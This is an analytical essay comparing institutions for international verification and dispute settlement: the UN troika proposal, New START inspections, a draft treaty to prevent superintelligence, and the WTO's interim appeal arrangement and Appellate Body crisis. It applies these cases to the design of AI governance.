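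On 3 October 1960 Nikita Khrushchev asked the UN General Assembly to replace the Secretary-General with three officials, one each for the Western, socialist and neutral states. The plan became known as the troika. Khrushchev argued that no one person could fairly interpret and carry out the decisions of the Assembly and the Security Council for three groups with opposed interests. He accused the Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, of siding with the colonial powers in the Congo, but thought another Secretary-General would repeat the mistake. According to the UN General Assembly's *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960), he admitted that the West would have no faith in a Secretary-General from a socialist country, called this understandable, and asked why his side should trust the West's candidate.

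Khrushchev applied this argument to disarmament too. He said that if countries disarmed and set up an international force, its commander would act on conscience, and capitalists, communists and neutrals had different ideas of conscience. A government could object to a single head of AI inspections for the same reason.

He answered the charge that three officials would paralyse the UN by saying they would have to find decisions acceptable to all three groups. A decision that suited only one group was unrealistic, he said, because no group could impose it by force. He was right that an international official cannot coerce a great power. But the permanent members of the Security Council could already veto the large decisions, and the Soviet Union had voted for the Congo operation. The three officials would have had to be unanimous, as Time's *The Three Horses* pointed out, so Moscow could have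 approved an operation in the Council and then stopped it over any detail of how the UN carried it out.

The Soviet plan would have given neutral states a third of the executive, but Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister of neutral India, told the Assembly that an executive pulling in different directions could not act adequately or quickly. King Hussein of Jordan thought the Soviet proposals were barely concealed attempts to destroy the UN. That afternoon, in the UN General Assembly's *883rd Plenary Meeting* (1960), Hammarskjöld replied that every state except the big powers needed the UN to protect it. Small states would therefore lose most from a weak executive.

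The plan also required a Charter amendment, which any permanent member could block. In July 1961 Hammarskjöld rejected a milder version that would have divided all secretariat posts equally among the three groups, and another that would have given him a deputy from each, according to Papers Past's *Plans For Changed U.N. Administration*. He died in a plane crash that September. Two weeks later the Soviet Union accepted a single official, with three deputies who would have no veto (Papers Past's *Soviet 'Troika' Plan Dropped*). The two sides kept bargaining over whether the new Secretary-General must consult his deputies on every issue, a requirement Time called "a vestigial veto". The post went to U Thant of Burma, who had attacked the troika as a device to weaken the UN (United Nations' *U Thant*).

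### Rivals who inspect each other

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, avoided this quarrel in their nuclear arms treaties by having no common executive. The last of these was New START, formally the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. It took effect in February 2011 and limited each side's long-range nuclear forces to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

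Each government listed its weapons and their locations in a shared database and notified the other of changes. The two had agreed in advance how to count warheads. An earlier treaty had assigned a set number of warheads to each type of missile, whatever it carried. In July 2009 this method gave an American total of over 5,900 warheads, when the Pentagon put the real figure below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. New START counted the warheads mounted on each missile, though it counted each bomber as carrying one.

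Each side then checked the other's entries with its own inspectors, up to 18 times a year. Type One inspections covered missile, submarine and air bases, where inspectors confirmed how many weapons were present and how many warheads the missiles carried. Type Two inspections covered places such as storage and repair sites, where inspectors checked weapons that were not deployed and confirmed that those reported as destroyed or converted really had been. Each side also watched the other with satellites and other sensors, which the treaty calls national technical means. Neither could interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them, apart from existing practices such as covers at missile bases. A government that wanted to cheat had to fool both the inspectors and the satellites, and neither side had to rely on an international official's loyalty.

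A Bilateral Consultative Commission, made up of a delegation from each side, handled disagreements. It had no judge or casting vote, so it could settle only what both governments agreed to settle. It did well on practical questions. Its first two joint statements, in April 2011, covered when inspection teams could arrive and what equipment they could use to take photographs, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Treaty text* (2010). In February 2012 it agreed how much flight data from missile tests each side would hand over, as a text published by the US Department of Defense shows. Either government could also raise a suspected new kind of weapon with the commission. Both sides gained from settling such matters, and neither lost much if the answer went slightly against it.

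### How New START stopped

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. By the time the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia had invaded Ukraine and the United States was arming Ukraine. That August, Russia barred US inspectors from its sites, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms. In *New New START or New Finish?*, an episode of their arms control podcast, Lewis and Stein (2022) asked how anyone could carry out on-site inspections during a conventional war.

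The Commission was due to discuss the problem in Cairo in late November, but Russia called off the meeting just before it began. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, while promising to respect its numerical limits. The treaty lets a government withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests, but it does not provide for suspension. Nobody could rule on whether the suspension was allowed, because the Commission was the only forum for disputes and could not meet without Russia's agreement.

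New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits temporarily, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, when the Kremlin said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In November, Putin, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026).

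Mutual inspection therefore worked for about nine years between governments that were already on poor terms, but it did not survive a war in which one was arming the other's enemy. There was no secretariat to continue a reduced programme, as the IAEA has done at Iran's Bushehr plant. The satellites kept working, so each side could still count silos, submarines and bombers, though not the warheads inside a missile. Rivals in AI would learn less without inspections, because a satellite can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that most of the technical methods for checking this from a distance needed years of research, and that physical inspection could often substitute for them. An AI agreement would therefore depend on the kind of site access that Russia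 cut off in the nuclear case.

### A council of two for superintelligence

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, published a draft treaty under which countries would check one another and set up a common body. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The draft has fifteen articles and is meant to prevent such AI until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

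The draft sets its limits in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform when training a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for some leading models of 2025. Further training of an existing model may use no more than 10²³ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval, and smaller runs do not. Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach the approval threshold in about a week and the ban in two years. The draft sets the chip limit at this level partly because an undeclared cluster below it could make a small breach but would need a long time to make a serious one.

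An Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It sets policy, adopts the budget and approves inspections of suspected sites. It can admit more members and invite other governments to take part in debates, but its decisions require consensus. Only Council members pay for the regular budget.

The secretariat, called the Coalition Technical Body, tracks chips, monitors how their owners use them and coordinates inspections. The Council appoints its Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall them. Either Council member may veto the Technical Body's decisions. The draft has no rule like Article 100 of the UN Charter to stop governments from instructing the staff, and it explicitly gives some of the work to governments. Each member state sends a representative to the division that decides which research to restrict, and the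 United States and China supply auditors who work inside high-risk organisations.

Inspections also rely on national inspectors. A training run that needs approval cannot begin until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. Any party may request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but it goes ahead only if the Council approves it by consensus. The host government then has 24 hours to grant access, and both it and the requesting government must accept the members of the team. No country has to admit more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

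Disputes under the draft move much faster than at the WTO. An accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the complainant is still dissatisfied, it can go to the Council, which may ask the Technical Body for evidence. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range up to military strikes on AI hardware. There is no court or appeal.

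The draft also supports separate American and Chinese verification programmes that rely on each country's intelligence services. The Technical Body must give both governments everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. This addresses Khrushchev's complaint better than the troika did. The body would have one administrator, but a biased one could not hide an inspection result from either power.

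### When the two disagree

No article makes a Council member step aside when it is the one under suspicion. The effect of a deadlock depends on the decision:

| Decision | Rule in the draft | Result if Washington and Beijing disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Inspectors from both approve in writing | The run does not start |
| Emergency cut in a threshold | The Director-General acts alone for 30 days, then both must agree | The old threshold returns |
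| Challenge inspection | Both agree | Nobody inspects |
| Finding of a violation | Both agree | The Council makes no finding |
| Choice of Director-General | Both agree | The post stays empty |
| Protective action | Any party may act on credible evidence, and the Council reviews it afterwards | The action goes ahead without an agreed judgment on it |

A deadlock over a training run is safe because the run does not happen, but a deadlock over inspecting a suspected site protects the suspect. If China believed that the United States was training a forbidden model at a secret site, the American member could refuse the inspection, leaving China with only its own intelligence and the right to take protective action. The draft would thus make a peaceful inspection easier to block than an attack.

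Thresholds are a slower problem. The paper estimates that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a run at the 10²⁴ limit would match one that had needed 9 × 10²⁴ operations at the start. The draft restricts the research behind this trend, but if the restriction worked badly, either government could prevent the threshold from being lowered.

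Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule because it makes the limits hard to relax under short-term pressure, and they want few governments involved so that the Council can act quickly. They hope the deadlines are short enough for governments to wait for a ruling before using force, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They also think every side would lose a race to superintelligence, so cheating only appears to be in a state's interest. If both governments believed this, they would have little reason to obstruct each other. But Scher and colleagues say that neither was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and a government that doubted the danger would be the most likely to cheat.

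Routine monitoring would be more likely to continue during a dispute, because inspectors and cameras would already be in the declared sites. If the Technical Body cannot tell what a site's chips are doing, the owner must switch them off. This default rule is strong, but a Council member could use its general veto over the Technical Body to protect its own data centres. Later sections discuss ways to resolve such deadlocks.

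### Why other states would obey

Hammarskjöld's point about smaller states also applies here. A French laboratory planning a medium-sized training run would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. France would have no vote on the limits, and the two powers could amend the agreement without its consent.

The authors reply that decision-making should reflect where power over AI lies. They expect nearly all states to join a coalition led by Washington and Beijing because of the two countries' influence, the security the coalition offers and access to AI chips, which the draft denies to outsiders. They also foresee a larger Council, with seats for other countries that have particular leverage. Taiwan and the Netherlands have such leverage, since a Taiwanese company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and a Dutch company is the only maker of a machine needed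 to produce them.

The paper cites as a precedent the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also gives a few states a privileged position and has 191 parties. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea joined, left and then tested one. The authors consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so by their own standard four exceptions would be far too many. Pressure could bring in many governments that resented the terms, but some of them would then help inspectors as little as possible. The authors acknowledge a similar risk, that the draft's lighter monitoring of sensitive sites such as military data centres could weaken the agreement if other states thought it unfair.

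The IAEA's reserved Board seats are a cheaper guarantee, since they come without a veto.

### National intelligence in a common body

Inspectors who share everything with two governments may look like those governments' spies, and American intelligence exploited the UN inspections in Iraq in the 1990s. Under the draft, a company in a third country would know that its declarations and monitoring records were going to the American and Chinese governments.

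The sharing rule could also discourage states from providing intelligence. If American agencies told the Technical Body about a secret Chinese data centre, it would have to pass the report to China, which could then move the chips and look for the source. The draft requires the Technical Body to protect secrets and to reveal informants' names only when strictly necessary, but it does not specify which duty takes priority when the information concerns one of the two powers.

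Under the proposal, the Technical Body would depend mainly on governments for intelligence. The proposal argues that requiring the body to build an adequate spy service of its own would be unprecedented and seems unnecessary, because governments already have strong reasons to watch each other. It notes that the IAEA used members' intelligence to investigate undeclared nuclear work in Iran. It also suggests borrowing a rule from intelligence services, which forbids recipients to pass on information without the provider's permission. That rule would protect sources, but the Technical Body could not follow it and still share everything with both powers. The IAEA's practice fits the purpose better, because the Agency investigates the tips governments give it and reports what its own inspectors find.

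## The case for going ahead without the states that refuse

Reserved seats and vetoes help only if a state wants to take part. If a leading state refuses and the others wait for it, the most reluctant government decides for everyone. Supporters of the fourth view want the willing governments to set up a body whose rules require nothing from the absent state, and to let that state join later on the same terms.

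WTO members have been testing this idea since 2020. With no members left on the Appellate Body, 19 of them (counting the European Union as one) set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, or MPIA, to hear appeals in disputes among themselves.

### An appeals court built on one article

Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules lets two governments settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree. Its drafters saw it as an alternative to the whole panel process, and before the MPIA, members had used it only once, on a factual matter. It suited the MPIA's founders because no member can block an award. The two parties agree in advance to abide by it, and the other members are notified but don't vote on it.

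Under the WTO's *Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement Pursuant to Article 25 of the DSU* (MPIA, 2020), participants commit to use Article 25 arbitration for appeals as long as the Appellate Body cannot hear them. A government joins by notifying the Dispute Settlement Body, and no other member can block it from joining. Once a panel exists in a dispute between two participants, they have 60 days to sign an arbitration agreement for that case.

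The panel then works as usual and gives its final report to the two governments. Either government can ask the panel to suspend its work, up to ten days before the report is due to go to all WTO members. The agreement treats this as a joint request, so the other side cannot object. The suspension keeps the report out of the ordinary procedure, in which an appeal would go to the empty Appellate Body. Either government then has 20 days to appeal. If neither does, both give up the right to appeal, and the members adopt the panel report by reverse consensus.

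Three arbitrators hear each appeal, drawn from a standing pool of ten by the same rotation that the Appellate Body used, so litigants cannot pick their judges. An arbitrator may be a citizen of a litigant country, but two citizens of the same country may not sit together. Each participant may nominate one candidate for the pool, who must have no ties to any government. The people who propose names for the Appellate Body screen the nominees for expertise, and the participants choose among them by consensus.

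The Appellate Body emptied because appointing its members required consensus across the WTO. The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) also chooses its arbitrators by consensus, but only participants can object. Its founding text sets no fixed term for arbitrators. Participants agreed to renew part of the pool periodically, and an updated pool took over in June 2025. If they could not agree on new arbitrators, the old pool would apparently stay in place.

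Deadlines run from the notice of appeal. The other side responds by day 18 and interested third governments by day 21. The arbitrators hold a hearing between days 30 and 45 and issue the award by day 90, unless both parties accept a delay. The usual WTO rules on compliance and retaliation then apply.

The founders also tried to address some American complaints about the Appellate Body, which often overran its deadline and gave opinions on points it did not need to decide. MPIA arbitrators may rule only on issues that the parties have raised and that are necessary to resolve the dispute. They can also limit the length of submissions. In the first MPIA case, each side could normally file up to 27,000 words or 40 per cent of the length of the panel report, whichever was more, according to Pauwelyn (2023), *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*.

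| | Appellate Body | MPIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree on the judges | Every WTO member present | Participants only |
| Whose disputes it hears | Any member's | Those between two participants |
| How a ruling takes effect | Members adopt it by reverse consensus | It binds the parties without a vote |
| Time taken | 360 days on average for the last 20 appeals | 74 days for the first award, 90 for the second |
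| Length of ruling | 112 pages on average for the last ten | 39 pages for the first award |

### Six years of results

Cambodia joined the MPIA in September 2026, bringing it to 62 WTO members, or 35 if the EU and its member states count as one. These members account for 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to European Commission figures in The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). China was a founder, Japan joined in 2023, and Britain decided to join in 2025, when it saw "no immediate prospect" of the Appellate Body being repaired (IELP Blog's *The UK Joins the MPIA*, 2025).

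The participants' 60.4 per cent share of world trade overstates the arrangement's reach, because an appeal is possible only if both governments take part. If countries traded with each other in proportion to their size, only about 36 per cent of world trade (0.604 × 0.604) would be between two participants. Some of that is trade within the EU, and disputes over it do not go to the WTO.

The arbitrators issued their first award on 21 December 2022. The EU had complained about Colombia's anti-dumping duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, and a panel had ruled against Colombia. On appeal, the arbitrators reversed one of the panel's findings and upheld three. Colombia disagreed with parts of the award but praised the procedure and promised to comply.

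The second award, in July 2025, went against a great power, China. Chinese courts had ordered companies not to pursue lawsuits abroad over patents needed to meet a technical standard while a related case was running in China. The EU argued that the orders kept European companies from enforcing their rights elsewhere. The panel largely sided with China, and the EU appealed on 22 April 2025 (Third World Network). On 21 July the arbitrators largely reversed the panel. They held that the WTO's agreement on intellectual property obliges members not to frustrate one another's systems for protecting it (Wolters Kluwer, *The WTO arbitration decision against China*).

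China has since taken what China IPR's *China's ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026) calls an important step towards carrying out the ruling. This is the best evidence that the arrangement can get a strong state to comply, although giving up one type of court order is easier than dismantling a tariff or admitting inspectors. The EU has also brought a second patent case against China, over Chinese courts that set worldwide licence fees, but the panel in that case dates only from 19 March 2026 (Wolters Kluwer's *Questions for DG Trade as DS632 heads to a WTO Panel*).

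The MPIA has produced only two awards in six years, but an appeal route can also work by removing the temptation to stall. Canada settled a complaint by Australia about wine, and Costa Rica and Mexico let members adopt a panel report on avocados without an appeal. According to a study for the European Parliament (2026), participants have settled three disputes after the panel's ruling. Nobody can show that the MPIA caused these outcomes, since governments settled disputes before it existed. The study also lists 34 appeals to the empty Appellate Body that were still pending at the end of 2025, none of them between two participants.

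Pelc (2024), *Institutional innovation in response to backlash*, uses a database of trade measures from 2008 to 2022 to compare how pairs of countries treated each other. It finds that after joining, participants imposed fewer harmful measures on one another and took more liberalising ones, and that the effect grew over time. But the data end within days of the first award, and most harmful measures affected all trading partners at once, so the finding rests on a short period and a minority of measures.

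Pelc found that governments whose exporters faced many foreign barriers were more likely to join, while governments that had imposed many barriers were not noticeably less likely to do so. His model correctly ranked Japan as the most likely next participant. It ranked the United States outside the top ten, with a well below even chance of joining.

### Outsiders, and the pressure to repair the main system

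Twelve of the 30 most frequent users of WTO dispute settlement remain outside the arrangement, including the United States, India, South Korea, Russia and Indonesia. The United States and India filed 15 of the 34 stalled appeals. The arrangement therefore does nothing about the United States, the government that caused the appeals to stall.

Supporters reply that outsiders can still use the procedure for a single case. Türkiye, which has not joined, agreed to appeal arbitration with the EU in a dispute over medicines. Indonesia declined a similar invitation and appealed to the empty Appellate Body instead. In 2021 the EU changed its law so that it can retaliate against a government that blocks a ruling in this way. Pelc points out that retaliating without WTO authorisation would itself break the rules. The EU has also used the tactic it condemns, appealing to the empty body in disputes with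 Russia and Indonesia.

Participants could also break their promise. Pelc notes that if one of them appealed to the Appellate Body anyway, the other party would have no formal way to challenge it. When he wrote, participants had kept the promise, signing the arbitration agreement on time in all 11 disputes between them that had reached a panel.

India worries more about the MPIA's effect on the WTO as a whole. Lari-Williams (2026), in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, summarises its view that if the MPIA works well enough for its members, pressure on the United States to restore the Appellate Body will fade. Some evidence supports this. In July 2026 the European Union told other members that the MPIA was "ever more important", repeated that reform talks should wait, and saw no particular need even for information sessions on the subject.

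The MPIA's participants deny that they have settled for the stopgap. In the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026), their ministers called reform of the whole system "our priority objective", and the MPIA's founding text ends the arrangement once the Appellate Body is fully working again. The United States also refused to fill the vacancies before the MPIA existed, when every other member was feeling the loss. It took part in serious reform talks under President Biden while the MPIA was running, and the resulting 2024 draft appears to borrow the MPIA's time and word limits. India's argument is therefore a weak account of American behaviour but a stronger one of the participants, who can now wait for a more helpful government in Washington.

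A further objection is that the MPIA may reproduce the fault that led the United States to block the Appellate Body. Under the MPIA's founding text, awards cannot add to members' obligations. Yet Syam (2026), in *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance*, argues that the patent award in effect did so by reading into the TRIPS agreement a duty not to frustrate other countries' patent systems. Syam, who works at the South Centre, fears that governments could use this duty to attack measures taken in the public interest. Word limits and deadlines make rulings shorter and quicker but do not stop arbitrators from reading an unclear text broadly.

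### The quarrel over agreements among some members

The MPIA is part of a larger dispute about whether some WTO members may make rules without the rest. A plurilateral agreement binds only the members that sign it, but adding one to the WTO's treaties requires a consensus of all members, including those that will not sign.

At the WTO ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026, India alone blocked an agreement on investment procedures that 129 countries support. *After Yaoundé* (2026), by two researchers at the German Institute of Development and Sustainability (IDOS), puts the count at 165 to 1. The researchers think India is protecting its veto, since it already negotiates similar rules in bilateral deals. India's stated objection is that agreements among only some members undermine consensus, a reasonable worry for a government that expects to be in the minority on other subjects.

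Some governments that object to plurilateral agreements also take part in them. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) points out that the African, Caribbean and Pacific group criticises such agreements although two thirds of its members are in the one on investment. In July the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan questioned the status of the e-commerce agreement that its signatories had decided to apply among themselves (Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal*, 2026). Yet Brazil and Pakistan were founding participants in the MPIA, which also applies only among the WTO members that have joined it.

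Critics, including South Africa, called the MPIA a plurilateral agreement too. Some former negotiators said that it rewrote Article 25 and so needed every member's approval. Pauwelyn replies that it is only a political commitment, and that each appeal rests on an agreement between two litigants under an article that all members accepted in 1994. This argument has held up in practice. The United States called the MPIA an "ersatz Appellate Body" and objected to paying for it from the WTO's budget, but did not pursue the objection in the budget committee.

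An agreement on the regulation of services avoided the veto in a similar way. Its 55 participants wrote the new rules into their own national lists of commitments, and it entered into force in 2024. The investment and e-commerce agreements could not be adopted this way, so their supporters must either persuade India or apply the rules outside the WTO. The IDOS researchers expect more groups to do the latter, and doubt that governments will keep negotiating in an organisation that cannot incorporate the agreements they reach.

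### A club for AI

An AI treaty could prevent much of this quarrel with its own version of Article 25. The clause would let any group of members inspect or audit one another, using the body's staff and methods, without a vote by the others. It would have to be in the treaty from the start, because a government that later wanted to block the group could also block an amendment adding it.

A club would be most useful for audits. Members could accept one another's audit reports, so that a developer needed only one audit, and refuse to admit unaudited models. If the club included enough large markets, developers in a country that stayed out would have a commercial reason to submit to audits, whatever their government thought. That government could also accept an audit of a single model without joining, as Türkiye did with its one appeal. The club could build on the existing network of national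 AI institutes.

When Colombia removes a duty on Belgian fries, Belgium benefits whatever the United States does. A ban on training dangerous AI models protects its participants only if the states able to train them also obey. If one of those states stays out, the others give up an advantage and still face the danger. Verification is also much harder, because the participants' inspectors could not enter the absent state's data centres. If Taiwan and the Netherlands took part, the participants could count the advanced chips and chipmaking machines shipped from there to the absent state. That would suggest how much it could train, but not what it was training.

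If governments weigh AI rules as they weigh trade rules, Pelc's findings suggest that those worried about other countries' AI systems would join first. A government with the most advanced systems and little to fear from anyone else's would have the least reason to follow.

The absent power could also punish those who went ahead. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored sanctions, European governments created a payments channel called INSTEX so that companies could keep trading with Iran. Pelc writes that it failed largely because European banks feared provoking the United States. The MPIA has faced nothing comparable, perhaps because its appeals do outsiders little harm. An AI club would be more vulnerable to retaliation if its participants bought their chips or cloud computing from companies in the absent country. It would also need its own budget and its own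 computers for testing models.

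## Why the WTO Appellate Body stopped working

The MPIA exists because the WTO's own appeals court has had no judges since 2020. American officials blame the judges, who they say took powers that governments never gave them. Most other members blame the rule that let one government block appointments. A new international body needs a tighter mandate if the Americans are right, and a different way of appointing people if the others are.

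### Rulings nobody could block, judges anybody could

Before 1995, governments settled trade disputes under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and adopted each panel report by consensus, so the losing government could block the ruling against it. The WTO introduced reverse consensus, under which members adopt a report unless they all agree to reject it, and a standing Appellate Body (Ala’i 2026, *WTO Dispute Settlement*). Because a government could no longer block a bad report on its own, it wanted someone to correct the panel's legal mistakes.

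The Appellate Body's decisions were close to final. Under the WTO dispute rules, the parties must accept its report "unconditionally" unless every member, including the winner, agrees within 30 days to reject it. The drafters tried to limit this power. They confined the Appellate Body to points of law, gave it at most 90 days per appeal, and forbade it to "add to or diminish" the rights and obligations in the agreements. But they set no penalty for breaking these limits and gave nobody the job of ruling on whether the judges had broken them. If a government thought the judges were exceeding their powers, the only action it could take alone was to object to appointments.

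The drafters gave three of the first seven Appellate Body members, chosen by lot, two-year terms instead of the usual four, so that the terms would not all end together. They did not provide for a deadlock over appointments. In most WTO bodies, WTO members may vote when they cannot reach consensus. The WTO's founding agreement excludes voting in the Dispute Settlement Body, which makes the appointments, so any WTO member has the right to block one. WTO members also have a duty to fill vacancies, and the rules do not specify whether the duty or the right prevails.

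### From seven judges to none

In May 2016 the United States objected to a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean law professor, on the grounds that in reports he had worked on, judges had ruled on questions that the disputes did not raise. Three judges write each report together, so the United States was holding one judge responsible for the work of all three. Votes were secret, but this did not protect him because everyone knew which cases he had heard. His colleagues wrote to WTO members that tying reappointment to particular rulings would damage trust in the judges' independence.

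Members agreed on a successor within six months. According to the US Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*, the Trump administration went further and blocked replacements as terms expired. The Biden administration kept the block and tied appointments to talks on reform.

| Date | Event | Judges left |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Members fill two seats, including Chang's | 7 |
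| June 2017 | Ricardo Ramírez-Hernández completes his second term | 6 |
| August 2017 | Hyun Chong Kim resigns to become South Korea's trade minister | 5 |
| December 2017 | Peter Van den Bossche completes his second term | 4 |
| September 2018 | Shree Servansing leaves after the United States refuses him a second term | 3 |
| December 2019 | The terms of Ujal Singh Bhatia and Thomas Graham end | 1 |
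| November 2020 | Hong Zhao's term ends | 0 |

The Appellate Body closed gradually because its judges' terms ended at different times. For two and a half years, every government could work out when appeals would stop, but the members found no way around the U.S. objection. Two terms expired on 10 December 2019, leaving one judge when an appeal needs three (*U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear*, *American Journal of International Law*, 2020).

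Judges whose terms had expired still finished a few cases. The last report, on Australia's plain packaging rules for cigarettes, came out in June 2020, nearly two years after the first appeal in the case. Only one judge's term was still running by then, so at least two of the three who decided the case had served past the end of their terms. The United States had complained for years about both late reports and judges who stayed on.

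### Appealing to an empty court

Before 2019, governments appealed about two thirds of panel reports. An appeal delayed the winner, but it ended in a ruling. Now an appeal in practice ends the case, unless the parties settle. By April 2025, governments had appealed 32 panel rulings to the Appellate Body after it had lost all its members, according to Wikipedia's *Appellate Body*, which cites the WTO. Eleven of these rulings were in cases brought against the United States, and two were in cases it had brought.

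In February 2026, the United States added to the appeals that the Appellate Body cannot hear by appealing a panel ruling on tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that American diplomats blocked the proposal to appoint judges for the 95th time that same week. Such an appeal breaks no written rule, because the treaty gives every litigant a right to appeal.

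The lack of a working Appellate Body also affects disputes in which nobody has appealed. In April 2023, a panel ruled for Taiwan against Indian tariffs on technology goods. India appealed similar rulings won by Japan and the European Union. In this case, India and Taiwan have instead asked the other members nine times to postpone adopting the report, most recently until 27 October 2026, according to Third World Network. Without these extensions, India would have to accept the ruling or appeal it within 60 days, and Taiwan would probably end up with nothing enforceable. India therefore bargains with the threat of an appeal that nobody can hear, which was not possible before 2019.

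Some governments that lose WTO disputes still comply with the rulings. In April 2026 the EU amended its rules on palm-oil biofuels to carry out the ruling in a case Indonesia had won, according to the EU's own account in *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting of 21 April* (EEAS, 2026). In *Unappealable but not Unappealing* (2023), Howse argued that governments kept confidence in panels and went on bringing "a steady stream" of disputes.

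WTO members now file far fewer complaints. Jennifer Hillman, a former Appellate Body member, told the Senate Finance Committee (2020) that members had filed nearly 600 since 1995, which is more than 20 a year. The total reached 646 in the autumn of 2026, so they have filed only about eight a year since she testified. Governments may have had other reasons to file less, such as a preference for bargaining directly with Washington over tariffs. But a complainant has less reason to pay for a case if it expects the other side to appeal to a body that cannot hear the appeal.

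### The American charges and the replies

USTR's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) sets out the American case most fully, though some of its charges are much stronger than others.

The complaint about late rulings is the hardest to rebut. The treaty allows no exceptions to the 90-day limit for appeals, and USTR accepts that the judges generally met it until 2011. After that they routinely missed it without consulting the parties, and some appeals took more than a year. WTO remedies apply only to the future, so a winning country never recovers its losses from the delay. The Appellate Body's defenders attribute the delays to longer and more complicated appeals. Vacancies made the delays worse from 2017, but they do not explain those in the six years before.

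Judges who stayed on after their terms ended relied on Rule 15 of the Appellate Body's working procedures, which allowed them to finish cases they had begun. The treaty lets the judges draw up their procedures, but only WTO members may appoint judges. USTR adds that a judge who stays on collects a monthly stipend and daily fees until the case ends, and so gains from delay. Judges of the International Court of Justice also finish their cases after their terms, which shows that the practice is sensible, but governments wrote that permission into the Court's Statute, while the Appellate Body gave it to itself. The rule dated from the 1990s, and Washington raised little objection to it until 2017.

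USTR also objects that the judges reviewed facts, especially the meaning of a country's own laws, which it says WTO members had agreed to treat as fact. The United States once benefited from this practice. In 1997 it was defending a panel ruling that India's patent system fell short of WTO rules. India argued on appeal that the panel had misread Indian law, and the Appellate Body examined that law before upholding the panel on the main point. If only panels could interpret domestic law, a government would have no remedy when a panel misread its statutes.

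The treaty can be read to support either side of the argument over unnecessary rulings. It says the aim of a case is a positive solution to a dispute, which suggests that judges should stop once they have settled it. But it also requires the Appellate Body to "address each of the issues raised" in an appeal, and litigants raise many. The American complaint is strongest where the judges discussed points that no party had argued.

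The United States also objects to the Appellate Body's use of precedent. In 2008 the Appellate Body held that panels should follow its earlier interpretations unless they had "cogent reasons" not to, a phrase that appears in no WTO agreement. USTR argues that this bound governments to rulings in cases they had never joined, and made some of them reluctant to negotiate because they hoped to win the same thing through litigation. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the July 25, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025) gives precedent as its one example of U.S. concerns.

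Howse's reading of the panel reports issued since 2019 weakens this charge. Nobody can now reverse a panel for ignoring Appellate Body rulings, yet panels still follow them, and litigants have not asked them to do otherwise. Governments and exporters apparently want similar cases to be decided the same way, whether or not a higher court requires it. An American official could answer that the panels are repeating old mistakes out of habit.

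USTR's political argument behind these charges is that Congress did not approve rules "imposed by three individuals sitting in Geneva." Congress did approve the 1994 agreements, including the dispute rules, and a WTO ruling does not change American law. After losing a case, the United States can change its law, compensate the winner or accept retaliation. But if the judges went beyond the agreements, Congress had not approved the rules they added.

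### Zeroing

The most important charge is that the judges created obligations, and the clearest example involves a calculation called zeroing. A company dumps goods when it sells them abroad for less than at home. The difference is called the dumping margin, and the importing country may impose a duty equal to it.

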